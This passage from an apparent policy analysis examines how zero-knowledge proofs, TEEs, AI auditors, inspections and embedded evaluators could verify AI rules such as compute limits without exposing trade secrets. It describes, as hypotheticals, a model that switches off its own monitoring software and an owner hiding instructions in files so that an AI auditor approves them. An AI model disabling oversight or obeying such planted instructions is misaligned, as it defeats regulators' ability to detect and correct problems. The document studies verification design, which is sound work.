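For models with systemic risk, the Act adds duties to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A developer could prove that it ran a particular evaluation or that a particular filter was active. It would still take judgement to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable or the security adequate.

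California's SB 53 relies even more on written accounts, because large developers must follow the risk frameworks they publish. If a developer commits in its framework to running a named test before every release, a signed and dated record could show that it ran the test. But no program can check how well a developer has kept a commitment to consider whether its safeguards are sufficient.

Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. A program could check this by comparing two dates, but the developer supplies the date of discovery, and the proof would not cover incidents missing from the developer's log. Someone also has to decide what counts as a critical safety incident. One category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is hard to turn into an exact yes-or-no question.

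A zero-knowledge proof would add nothing to New York's disclosure statement, because developers have little reason to hide the company details it requires.

Seth and Sankarapu compared the evidence that seven sets of rules and guidelines assume with the access outside testers usually had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They found that testers could not completely check the claims under any of the seven. They rated the EU's duties for models with systemic risk as partly checkable if testers received more access, and SB 53 as needing access that testers did not yet have. They acknowledged that these ratings depend partly on one's view of what testers should be able to obtain.

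An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a third party to assess safety. SB 53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk but dropped that requirement. The annual audits in Illinois will give outsiders a role again. An auditor could accept a signed test score or compute total as evidence without seeing the weights, but to judge whether the developer had managed its risks well, the auditor would need to read its internal documents and question its staff.

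## What do yes-or-no answers still reveal?

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only the answer to a question, but someone who collects enough answers can work out the figure that each proof kept secret.

### Nine questions

Suppose a rival state knows only that our developer's run used between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, and may ask whether the run stayed below any limit it names. The developer answers truthfully and proves each answer in zero knowledge. The rival first asks about 10^26, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, then uses each answer to choose which half of the remaining range to search next.

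| Question | Below this limit? (× 10^25) | Answer | Remaining range (× 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | Yes | 1.00 to 10.00 |
| 2 | 3.16 | No | 3.16 to 10.00 |
| 3 | 5.62 | No | 5.62 to 10.00 |
| 4 | 7.50 | Yes | 5.62 to 7.50 |
| 5 | 6.49 | No | 6.49 to 7.50 |
| 6 | 6.98 | No | 6.98 to 7.50 |
| 7 | 7.23 | Yes | 6.98 to 7.23 |
| 8 | 7.10 | No | 7.10 to 7.23 |
| 9 | 7.17 | No | 7.17 to 7.23 |

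The top of the range starts at 100 times the bottom. Each answer reduces this ratio to its square root, so after n questions it is 100^(1/2^n). After nine questions the ratio is 1.009, so the rival knows the total to within about 1%. If the rival also knows that the developer trained on 20 trillion tokens, it can calculate that the model has between 597 and 603 billion parameters.

A developer would notice such a search, but separate rules can produce a milder version by accident. Suppose two rules set a limit of 10^26, and only the second counts synthetic data. The developer would pass the first rule and fail the second, because its synthetic data took it over the limit. Anyone who saw both results would know it had generated synthetic data.

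How much an answer reveals also depends on what the verifier expected. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information on average, and it carries the full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand, as in the rival's search. If a regulator was already 99% sure that a developer would pass, the average is about 0.08 bits. Routine confirmations therefore reveal little about a developer.

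### What an outsider can see around the proof

Many proof systems make the model's architecture public. Balan and colleagues point out that a proof of training usually also discloses the training procedure, because the public verification program contains it.

The training protocol that Peigné and colleagues published in June 2026 keeps both secret by publishing only a hash of the specification. Their security analysis still lists as public some training settings, the length of the run, the commitments, the tags from the network device, the proof sizes, the positions the auditor checked and the result.

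An observer can still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate scale. The developer commits to six arrays per layer at every step, with one hash for each, so 756 hashes per step would mean 126 layers, the number in Llama 3.1 405B. The scale can be inferred from the amount of storage used. If the developer keeps the weights from the latest 100 steps at two bytes per parameter and they take up 120 terabytes, anyone who learns that figure can calculate that the model has 600 billion parameters.

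Peigné and colleagues consider this acceptable because regulators already require developers to disclose both facts. This argument is reasonable for the EU's AI Office, which can ask for the number of parameters. It is weaker for California, whose law doesn't require a compute figure, and it doesn't apply to a rival state with no right to the information.

The maximum that the developer commits to before training is also public. A developer that chose 7.5 × 10^25 because it planned to use 7.2 × 10^25 would reveal roughly what it planned, so it should commit to the legal limit instead.

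Proof size reveals little in this protocol, because recursion compresses the proof to about 200 kilobytes for any model. Proving time reveals more, because proving a complete step takes about twice as long for a model with twice as many layers of the same width. The developer could hide the difference by delivering every proof at a fixed deadline, but the deadline would have to leave enough time for the slowest proof.

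Even hashes of network traffic can reveal the traffic if it is predictable, because the auditor can hash a guess and compare. In their security analysis, Peigné and colleagues prevent this by having the network device mix in a key that the auditor doesn't know. But the developer's side holds that key, and the analysis doesn't cover a developer that colludes with the device.

The developer can also learn what the regulator is looking for from its choice of checks, such as a question about one particular dataset. Checks at randomly chosen positions don't reveal this. Cankaya describes a similar trade-off for recorded traffic. If the hashes aren't labelled, the verifier can't tell which ones belong to which file, so it has to request stretches long enough to contain whole files. Labels let it request a single customer reply, but they also show it what kinds of files the data centre handles and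 when.

### Refusals and failures

A developer that exceeded a limit can't prove that it stayed below it, so failing to provide a proof suggests a violation. Answering harmless questions but refusing awkward ones suggests the same. Baker and colleagues note that verifiers can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as nuclear inspectors do. Peigné and colleagues likewise count missing or late evidence as non-compliance and don't let the auditor pick a replacement.

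Such strictness closes a loophole but can hurt an honest developer that has lost a file or suffered a hardware error. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations to tell malfunctions from cheating. An honest developer may then have to reveal more of its secrets because a chip malfunctioned.

### Fixing and rationing the questions

The nine-question search works because the rival chooses each limit after hearing the previous answer. Suppose a rule instead fixes nine limits in advance, each the same multiple of the one before. They divide the range into ten bands, and the top of each is 58% above the bottom. The rival would learn only that our developer's total lies between 6.3 × 10^25 and 10^26. Getting within 1% would take 511 fixed limits.

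Fixed questions also help protect the check from cheating. *AuditLock* (2026), a paper on audits of synthetic data, describes an experiment in which an analyst could repeatedly query 400 records, each with a hidden yes-or-no label, and receive exact averages. After 40 questions, the analyst had recovered 64% of the labels on average, compared with 50% from guessing. After 400 questions, the analyst had recovered all of them every time, and could then pass the audit with a model that had memorised the answers. Yes-or-no replies would leak information more slowly than exact averages, but the danger is similar.

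A developer that knows the questions can prepare for them, which is a serious drawback for a test of dangerous abilities but hardly matters for a compute total. Baker and colleagues describe an alternative in which the developer doesn't see the questions but confirms that the test program can output only "pass" or "fail". The program could also let the verifier run the model without reading individual weights.

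Limiting the number of questions limits what the verifier can learn, even if the verifier chooses them freely, because k yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^k possibilities. The limit has to cover everyone who might share answers, because three regulators with three questions each could together carry out the whole search above.

Another defence is to reveal only a coarse band. If the developer discloses only that its total lies between 10^25 and 10^26, a rival that knows the number of tokens can only narrow the model's size to between 83 and 833 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* includes a similar option, which discloses rough counts of restricted training data without showing which examples were counted. However, a regulator can't tell whether a developer is just above the bottom of a band or about to exceed it.

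Bands leak more if the regulator publishes a change as soon as it happens. Suppose our developer trains at a steady speed for 130 days, and a weekly bulletin reports whether the run has passed 10^25 operations. The run passes that threshold on day 18, so the bulletin changes after the third week. Someone who also knows the length of the run can calculate that the total will be between 6.2 × 10^25 and 9.3 × 10^25 operations.

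Releasing results in batches, for example once a quarter, hides the date of each result. Combining several developers' results hides more, because "eleven of twelve passed" doesn't identify the one that didn't. But the delay is a problem if the regulator also has to wait for the batch, because in 90 days the 16,000-chip cluster described earlier could perform another 5 × 10^25 operations.

### Why noise suits a legal limit badly

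Statistical agencies often protect individuals by adding random errors to published figures. Differential privacy measures how much protection this gives. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A small ε means that the output would be almost equally likely with or without that person's data, so it reveals little about them.

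For a compute limit, the record to protect is the developer's own. Suppose the developer's software gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. A compliant developer is three times as likely as a non-compliant one to return "below the limit", so ε, the measure of privacy loss, is ln 3, or about 1.1. The regulator can't be sure whether a developer complied, but a quarter of compliant developers would appear to have exceeded the limit. If the software gives the true answer 99% of the time, ε rises to about 4.6, which offers little privacy, and the software still misreports one developer in a hundred.

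Adding noise to the total causes the same difficulty near the limit. Our developer used 9.2 × 10^25 operations under California's definition. If the noise followed a Laplace distribution and averaged 10^25 in size, the developer would appear to exceed the 10^26 limit about 22% of the time. A developer that used 1.08 × 10^26 would have the same chance of appearing to comply. A court could hardly impose duties on one company and spare another because of a random number. The developer would also have to prove that it hadn't picked the noise itself.

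Repeated questions weaken the protection. If the regulator asks nine times, with fresh noise each time, and takes the majority answer, it will be right 95% of the time. The ε values for the nine answers add up to 9.9, so designers set a total budget to limit this sum. In *HXAI* (2026), a proposed system for household energy data, every question uses part of the budget, and detailed questions use more than general ones. The household's system refuses further questions once the budget is used up. A refusal depends only on how much of the budget remains, so it reveals nothing about the answer.

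Adding noise works better for statistics about many developers, such as roughly how much computing an industry used, where a small error doesn't change anyone's legal duties.

### An AI auditor with four possible answers

Many questions about a company's files can't be answered by an exact computation. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes letting an AI system read the files inside a TEE and answer the regulator's questions.

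1. The owner hashes every file, so it can't change any during the audit, and sets a limit on questions, such as 40.
2. Both sides check by remote attestation that the TEE is running the agreed auditor, whose code is public.
3. The regulator sends a question. The auditor can list, search and read the files to find the answer.
4. The auditor returns "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a simple filter blocks anything else.
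5. The owner and the auditor sign a running hash of everything they exchanged. The auditor encrypts its reasoning so that only the owner can open it, for example in court.

A question with four possible answers reveals at most log2(4) = 2 bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits. That is far too little to steal our developer's weights, but many valuable secrets are small. Finding our developer's compute total took nine questions, so 40 true-or-false answers could reveal four figures with the same precision. The limit on questions also has to apply across sessions, because a regulator that learned one bit per question could extract a 256-bit encryption key in seven sessions of 40.

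A strict limit on the number of questions may prevent a thorough audit. Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers, using five broad questions that a second AI system broke down into simpler ones. Each paper took between 23 and 54 questions, and seven took more than 40.

When Rowstron supplied the wrong paper, the system always correctly answered "no" when asked whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. The other three questions were only about the code, yet 18 of their 63 answers changed when the paper changed. Rowstron attributes this to borderline cases, but it means that a correctly signed answer can still differ between audits of the same code.

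Response times also leak information, because a slow answer suggests that the auditor had to search widely. Rowstron suggests making every answer take 20 minutes, but did not build this. Forty questions would then take more than 13 hours.

The prototype also had a much larger leak. It only imitated a TEE and sent the material it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so the owner had to trust Google with that material. A smaller model inside a real TEE would avoid this but reason less well. GPUs with their own TEEs could run larger models privately.

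The owner can also hide instructions in its files telling the auditor to approve them. The signed record would preserve the evidence, but the regulator can't read it without the owner's key. The regulator could use one of its questions to ask whether the files contain such instructions. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that AI systems able to work on secret data and release only a harmless result were one to four years away, and warned that they would need to resist manipulation better.

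Replacing the TEE with a zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware, but such a proof is difficult to construct if the auditor consults a person, an experiment or the web. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no method can give zero-knowledge proofs for every computation that relies on such outside answers in a standard theoretical model. They also show that this limit can be avoided if the outside source signs each answer, because a proof can then check the signatures while hiding the answers.

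## Can a regulator that receives only fixed answers discover new problems?

Limiting a regulator to a few agreed questions protects a developer's secrets, but it keeps the regulator from learning about problems nobody expected. Suppose an engineer at our developer notices that the new model has started switching off the software that monitors it. The compute total is still 7.2 × 10^25, so the regulator still has a valid proof that the total is below 10^26, but it doesn't learn that the model is switching off its monitoring.

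A fixed question can reveal only the kind of violation its writers anticipated. To find anything else, regulators have to read records, examine systems and talk to people without knowing what they will find. Developers most want to avoid this open-ended search, called regulatory discovery here.

### The case for fixed questions

A contract can't make someone forget a secret. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes how TargetSmart, a political data company, showed an investment firm its source code, client information and contracts during talks about a possible deal. According to TargetSmart's lawsuit, the firm was representing its main competitor and leaked the information despite a confidentiality agreement. A court could award damages but couldn't make the information secret again. Even an official who keeps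 every promise may later join a rival developer and remember which methods worked.

Fixed questions also bind the regulator. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, describe how a corrupt tax authority could choose whom it wants to audit, guess what their tax returns will contain and write its selection rule to match. They propose making the authority commit to its rule before it sees any returns. A compute regulator could likewise commit in advance to its question and its method of choosing samples. That would stop it from inventing a limit of 7 × 10^25 to catch our developer after learning the developer's approximate total.

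A regulator can fix its question without making it public. In Kroll and colleagues' scheme, an authority commits separately to its rule, the data and the result, then proves in zero knowledge that applying the rule to the data gives that result. A regulator could use this to show that it gave every developer the same hidden test, which none of them could have prepared for. Because the developer's data are also secret, the regulator and developer would need something like a TEE to run the test.

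Exact wording can also move a decision to the people who should make it. New York City's medical examiner used DNA-analysis software that a regulator had approved, but the approval didn't specify which software changes would require a new approval. Bamberger and colleagues write that employees in the examiner's office apparently decided this themselves. With a compute proof, someone must decide whether synthetic data count before the proof can run. Without one, a company lawyer might decide this without anyone outside the company knowing.

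The most important argument for using a fixed check between rival states may be that they would accept it. Suppose inspections would catch 90% of violations but only three of ten states would admit inspectors, while all ten would accept a fixed check that catches 50%. If one state cheats, and each is equally likely to be the one, inspections would catch it 27% of the time and the fixed check 50%. Inspections would probably catch it less than 27% of the time, because a state that plans to cheat is more likely to refuse them.

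### Problems the authors of a rule didn't foresee

Lawmakers often leave laws vague on purpose. They may be unable to agree on the details, may not know what situations will arise, or may want to see which approach works, as Kroll and colleagues explain. Courts and agencies then fill the gaps case by case. With a zero-knowledge proof, the details must be settled before the first case, when people know least about the risks.

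*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 almost always failed at arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such sudden jumps result from how tests are scored. Still, someone who had tested only the smaller models would have had little reason to write a rule about arithmetic ability.

Compute thresholds also lose their meaning as training methods improve. The same article cites an estimate that better algorithms do as much for language models every nine months as a doubling of training compute. If that continues, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will need, after m months,

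10^26 ÷ 2^(m/9)

After 30 months, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation models with about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the limit, and its proof would still pass. The article therefore recommends treating a threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny and updating it. The EU and California can both revise their thresholds, but to do so they need evidence of what models can do, which a compute proof doesn't provide.

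A growing share of computing also goes to using models rather than training them. Our developer's model needs about 1.2 × 10^12 operations per token, so generating 60 trillion tokens takes as much computing as training it did. A limit on training compute doesn't cover this use, even though models can become more capable by reasoning for longer.

Companies adapt to whatever a rule measures. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400. A check of the data rate would have correctly shown that the A800 was below the limit. A year later, the government dropped the data-rate limit and restricted the A800 in another way. It could see what Nvidia had done because the chip's specifications were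 public, whereas a zero-knowledge proof would have revealed only that the chip passed.

A rule that protects privacy can also remove the evidence of a different problem. Bamberger and colleagues point out that researchers need information such as race to find out whether a lender's apparently neutral rules disadvantage one group. Researchers would lack that information if lenders had to prove they never collected it, a requirement that might look like a good safeguard because American law restricts how lenders use it.

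They also warn that proofs could become too convenient. Redacting documents by hand takes time, so people have a reason to disclose more than they must. If a proof is easy to produce, that reason disappears, and so do the unexpected discoveries that come from reading the extra material.

Whether a regulator loses information therefore depends on what the proof replaces. The EU's AI Office would lose information if it accepted a yes-or-no answer instead of the documentation it can already request. California would gain some from the same answer, because developers that believe they are below its threshold file nothing now.

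### What inspectors missed in Iraq

For two decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, relied on checking what states had declared. A state listed its nuclear material, and inspectors examined the accounts, seals and stocks to see whether any was missing. In Iraq, they mainly checked reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found the declared fuel where it should be.

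After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers in Iraq, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors hadn't visited on their routine checks. The IAEA could already request special inspections of other places, but it had little information about where to look.

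Inspectors in North Korea learned from evidence that nobody had prepared for them. In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, but chemical analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. The agency asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

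In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol. States that adopt it must declare much more, including certain research and equipment manufacturing that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can take environmental samples and visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. The protocol also lets a state protect commercial secrets during a visit, for example by covering equipment unrelated to the inspectors' question.

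More than 140 states now have a protocol in force that grants this wider access, but the IAEA can't impose one. Iran applied one from 2016 until 2021.

The nuclear precedent suggests that inspectors can discover new problems, but it only partly applies to AI. Enriching uranium leaves particles that a cotton swab can pick up years later, even if the operator has cleaned the room. A training run leaves no such particles, so once a developer has deleted the weights and logs, the chips in the data centre will look the same to an inspector whatever they calculated.

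### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic is trying the opposite of a zero-knowledge proof by letting a few outsiders see a great deal and publish part of what they learn. In October 2026, it gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. They received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company can't veto their conclusions.

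Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. A compute proof is meant to protect the same secrets.

The first results showed that a yes-or-no answer can be true and still leave out useful information. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. The central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A zero-knowledge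 proof that 1.97 is less than 2 would have been valid, but it would have hidden how close the figure was to 2 and how uncertain it was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low but, unlike Anthropic, says those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The evaluators based this on extensive private data as well as the private report.

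Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Much of that material was open to several interpretations, so other experts might have reached different conclusions.

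Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact their text. Anthropic did neither, but the reviewers had seen only its internal report. The METR staff with deeper access learned more, though they could show readers less of what they learned. Two reviews on different subjects can't establish a rule, but a company has more reason to redact when evaluators have seen its most valuable secrets.

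*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught a recent incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss risks from models that a company uses internally and from weak procedures around them. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the point about timing also applies to proofs, because a signed test score for the released model contains no information about earlier versions.

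Before the October arrangement, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, and that METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR depends on the company's permission. METR's published disagreement shows that evaluators without legal powers can still find something, but they couldn't have forced Anthropic to act on it.

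Every outsider with access is another possible source of leaks. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### New questions for old records

A regulator could leave the records with the developer and still ask new questions later. The developer commits to detailed records as it works. When a new concern arises, the regulator writes a question about the records, and the developer proves the answer in zero knowledge. ZkAudit already works this way for small models.

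Courts could also use such commitments. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could order an organisation to open a commitment, perhaps under a confidentiality order, and check that nobody has changed the contents. *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (2022) describes a working prototype for criminal cases. Investigators keep their software secret but can later answer challenges from a defence expert, who can check the answers independently. The investigators don't need to know the challenges when they use the software.

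The method works only if the developer recorded the data needed to answer the new question. Suppose researchers discover in 2028 that a public dataset from 2025 plants a backdoor in models trained on it. A developer that had committed to every training document could prove whether they included the dataset, but one that had committed only to the number of operations in each step could not.

| Record committed during training and use | New question it could answer | Question it couldn't answer |
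|---|---|---|
| Operations in each step | Was the run also below a new, lower limit? | Did training include a particular dataset? |
| Every training document | Did training include a file that now seems dangerous? | What could the model do halfway through? |
| Regular checkpoints | When did a dangerous ability first appear? | Did staff know about it? |
| Input and output of every job | Did anyone use the model for fraud? | What ran on chips outside the scheme? |
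| Staff messages and incident logs | Did someone report a problem? | What did people agree in conversation? |

More useful records generally take up more storage. At two bytes per token, our developer's 20 trillion training tokens take up 40 terabytes. A thousand checkpoints take up 7.2 petabytes, 180 times as much. The developer could instead keep only the data, code and random seeds and recreate a checkpoint on request, but recreating one from late in the run would take nearly as much computing as the original training.

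The developer could also destroy the records. A commitment would show that something was missing but not what it contained. When a party deliberately destroys evidence, American courts can assume that it was unfavourable to that party, and Kroll and colleagues suggest similar treatment for commitments that nobody can open. This deters destruction only if the penalty for missing records is at least as severe as the penalty for what they would have shown. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system that prevents back-dating and makes deletions accountable. The system would reveal a deletion but couldn't recover the data.

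Bamberger and colleagues note another drawback, which they call stickiness. A commitment prevents tampering, but it also makes honest mistakes harder to correct. A developer that discovers its software has logged the wrong quantity for a month can't simply replace the entries. The researchers recommend planning how users can reopen a commitment when something unexpected happens.

### Disclosure that widens in steps

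The two sides could agree that a failed check leads to more disclosure, instead of choosing between one bit and full access. For a compute limit, the steps might be as follows.

1. The developer proves that its total is below the limit.
2. If the proof fails or doesn't arrive, the developer reveals the total within a coarse band and opens extra entries in its log.
3. If these don't explain the failure, an expert whom both sides accept examines the relevant records in a sealed room and reports only the cause.
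4. If suspicion remains, a court orders the developer to open its commitments to the regulator's experts.

This protects an honest developer from losing everything because of one faulty chip, and lets the regulator investigate without demanding full access from the start. Cankaya argues that such a procedure between states must end with a clear finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating. He cites the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. Governments went to war in 2003 over weapons that no longer existed, after inspectors had learned in 1991 that they had missed a real programme there.

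The steps also need deadlines. If steps 2 to 4 take 30 days each, the developer could keep training for another three months. The last step must also carry a substantial penalty, because a cheat loses very little if a violation leads only to another check. Cankaya draws on a model in which a cheat who wants to stay hidden gives up when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain.

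The main weakness for discovery is that the process starts only when a check fails. The model that switches off its monitoring software passes step 1, so the regulator never reaches step 2. Other events, such as a serious incident or an employee's report, would also have to trigger wider disclosure. In July 2026 METR published an outline of the questions outside investigators should answer after an AI agent acts against people's intentions, and of the access they might need.

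Random selection would help the regulator find problems that nobody has reported. If a public lottery chose 5% of training runs for a full examination, a developer with eight runs a year would have a 34% chance of at least one examination. The examiners could look for anything, but neither they nor the regulator could choose which runs to examine. A developer might have to open its records even if it had done nothing wrong.

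A regulator that wants more access could also abuse the steps, for example by setting a check so strict that ordinary hardware errors cause failures, then using each failure to demand more access. The developer therefore needs a say in what counts as a failure, and both sides need someone to settle disputes. A domestic court can do that, but rival states would first have to create a tribunal that both trust.

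### New programs in a sealed room

Cankaya's proposed auditing environment would let a regulator ask broader questions even when no check has failed. When the rules change, the two sides could install a new program in the sealed room to screen samples of the recorded network traffic.

Cankaya gives examples of rules that states might adopt, such as allowing only approved models to run, requiring models' written reasoning to stay readable, and banning uses like fraud or covert influence campaigns. He argues that a record of the inputs and outputs of every piece of work could, in principle, make it possible to check compliance with any such rule.

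Someone has to approve each new program. If the developer can veto it, the regulator can ask only what the developer allows. If the regulator can install any program it likes, it can use one to extract secrets. For example, a program presented as a fraud check could return "fail" if it finds fraud or if the model has an even number of layers. After the program had run on enough samples without fraud, its answers would reveal whether the number of layers is odd or even.

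The developer could find this trick by reading the program, but it would then know what the regulator was looking for and could warn the people involved. An independent judge could read the program instead, with technical help, much as a judge decides what police may search for under a warrant. Kroll and colleagues describe software verification, which can prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Such a proof would rule out the hidden test for layers if the specification covers only fraud, but it wouldn't show that the specification is lawful or sensible.

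Verification would be much harder if the program used a neural network to recognise fraud, because its rules would lie in millions of learned numbers instead of readable code. Broader questions are more likely to need such a network. Checking whether the total was below 10^26 takes a few lines of code that both sides can check. Asking whether anything unusual is happening might reveal the disabled monitoring, but the developer would have almost no idea which secrets could influence the answer.

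If a regulator can ask new questions, limiting the number of answers still restricts how much it can extract, but not which secrets those answers concern. The developer can work out beforehand what every possible answer would reveal only if the questions are fixed. The regulator can't gain the power to find unforeseen violations without also gaining the power to uncover trade secrets nobody thought to protect, because the same question could reveal either.

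Even an unrestricted program can search only what the network devices recorded. It could search the traffic for signs that a model had switched off its monitoring software. But if an engineer noticed this and agreed in person with a colleague not to report it, the regulator would have to question them to learn about the agreement.
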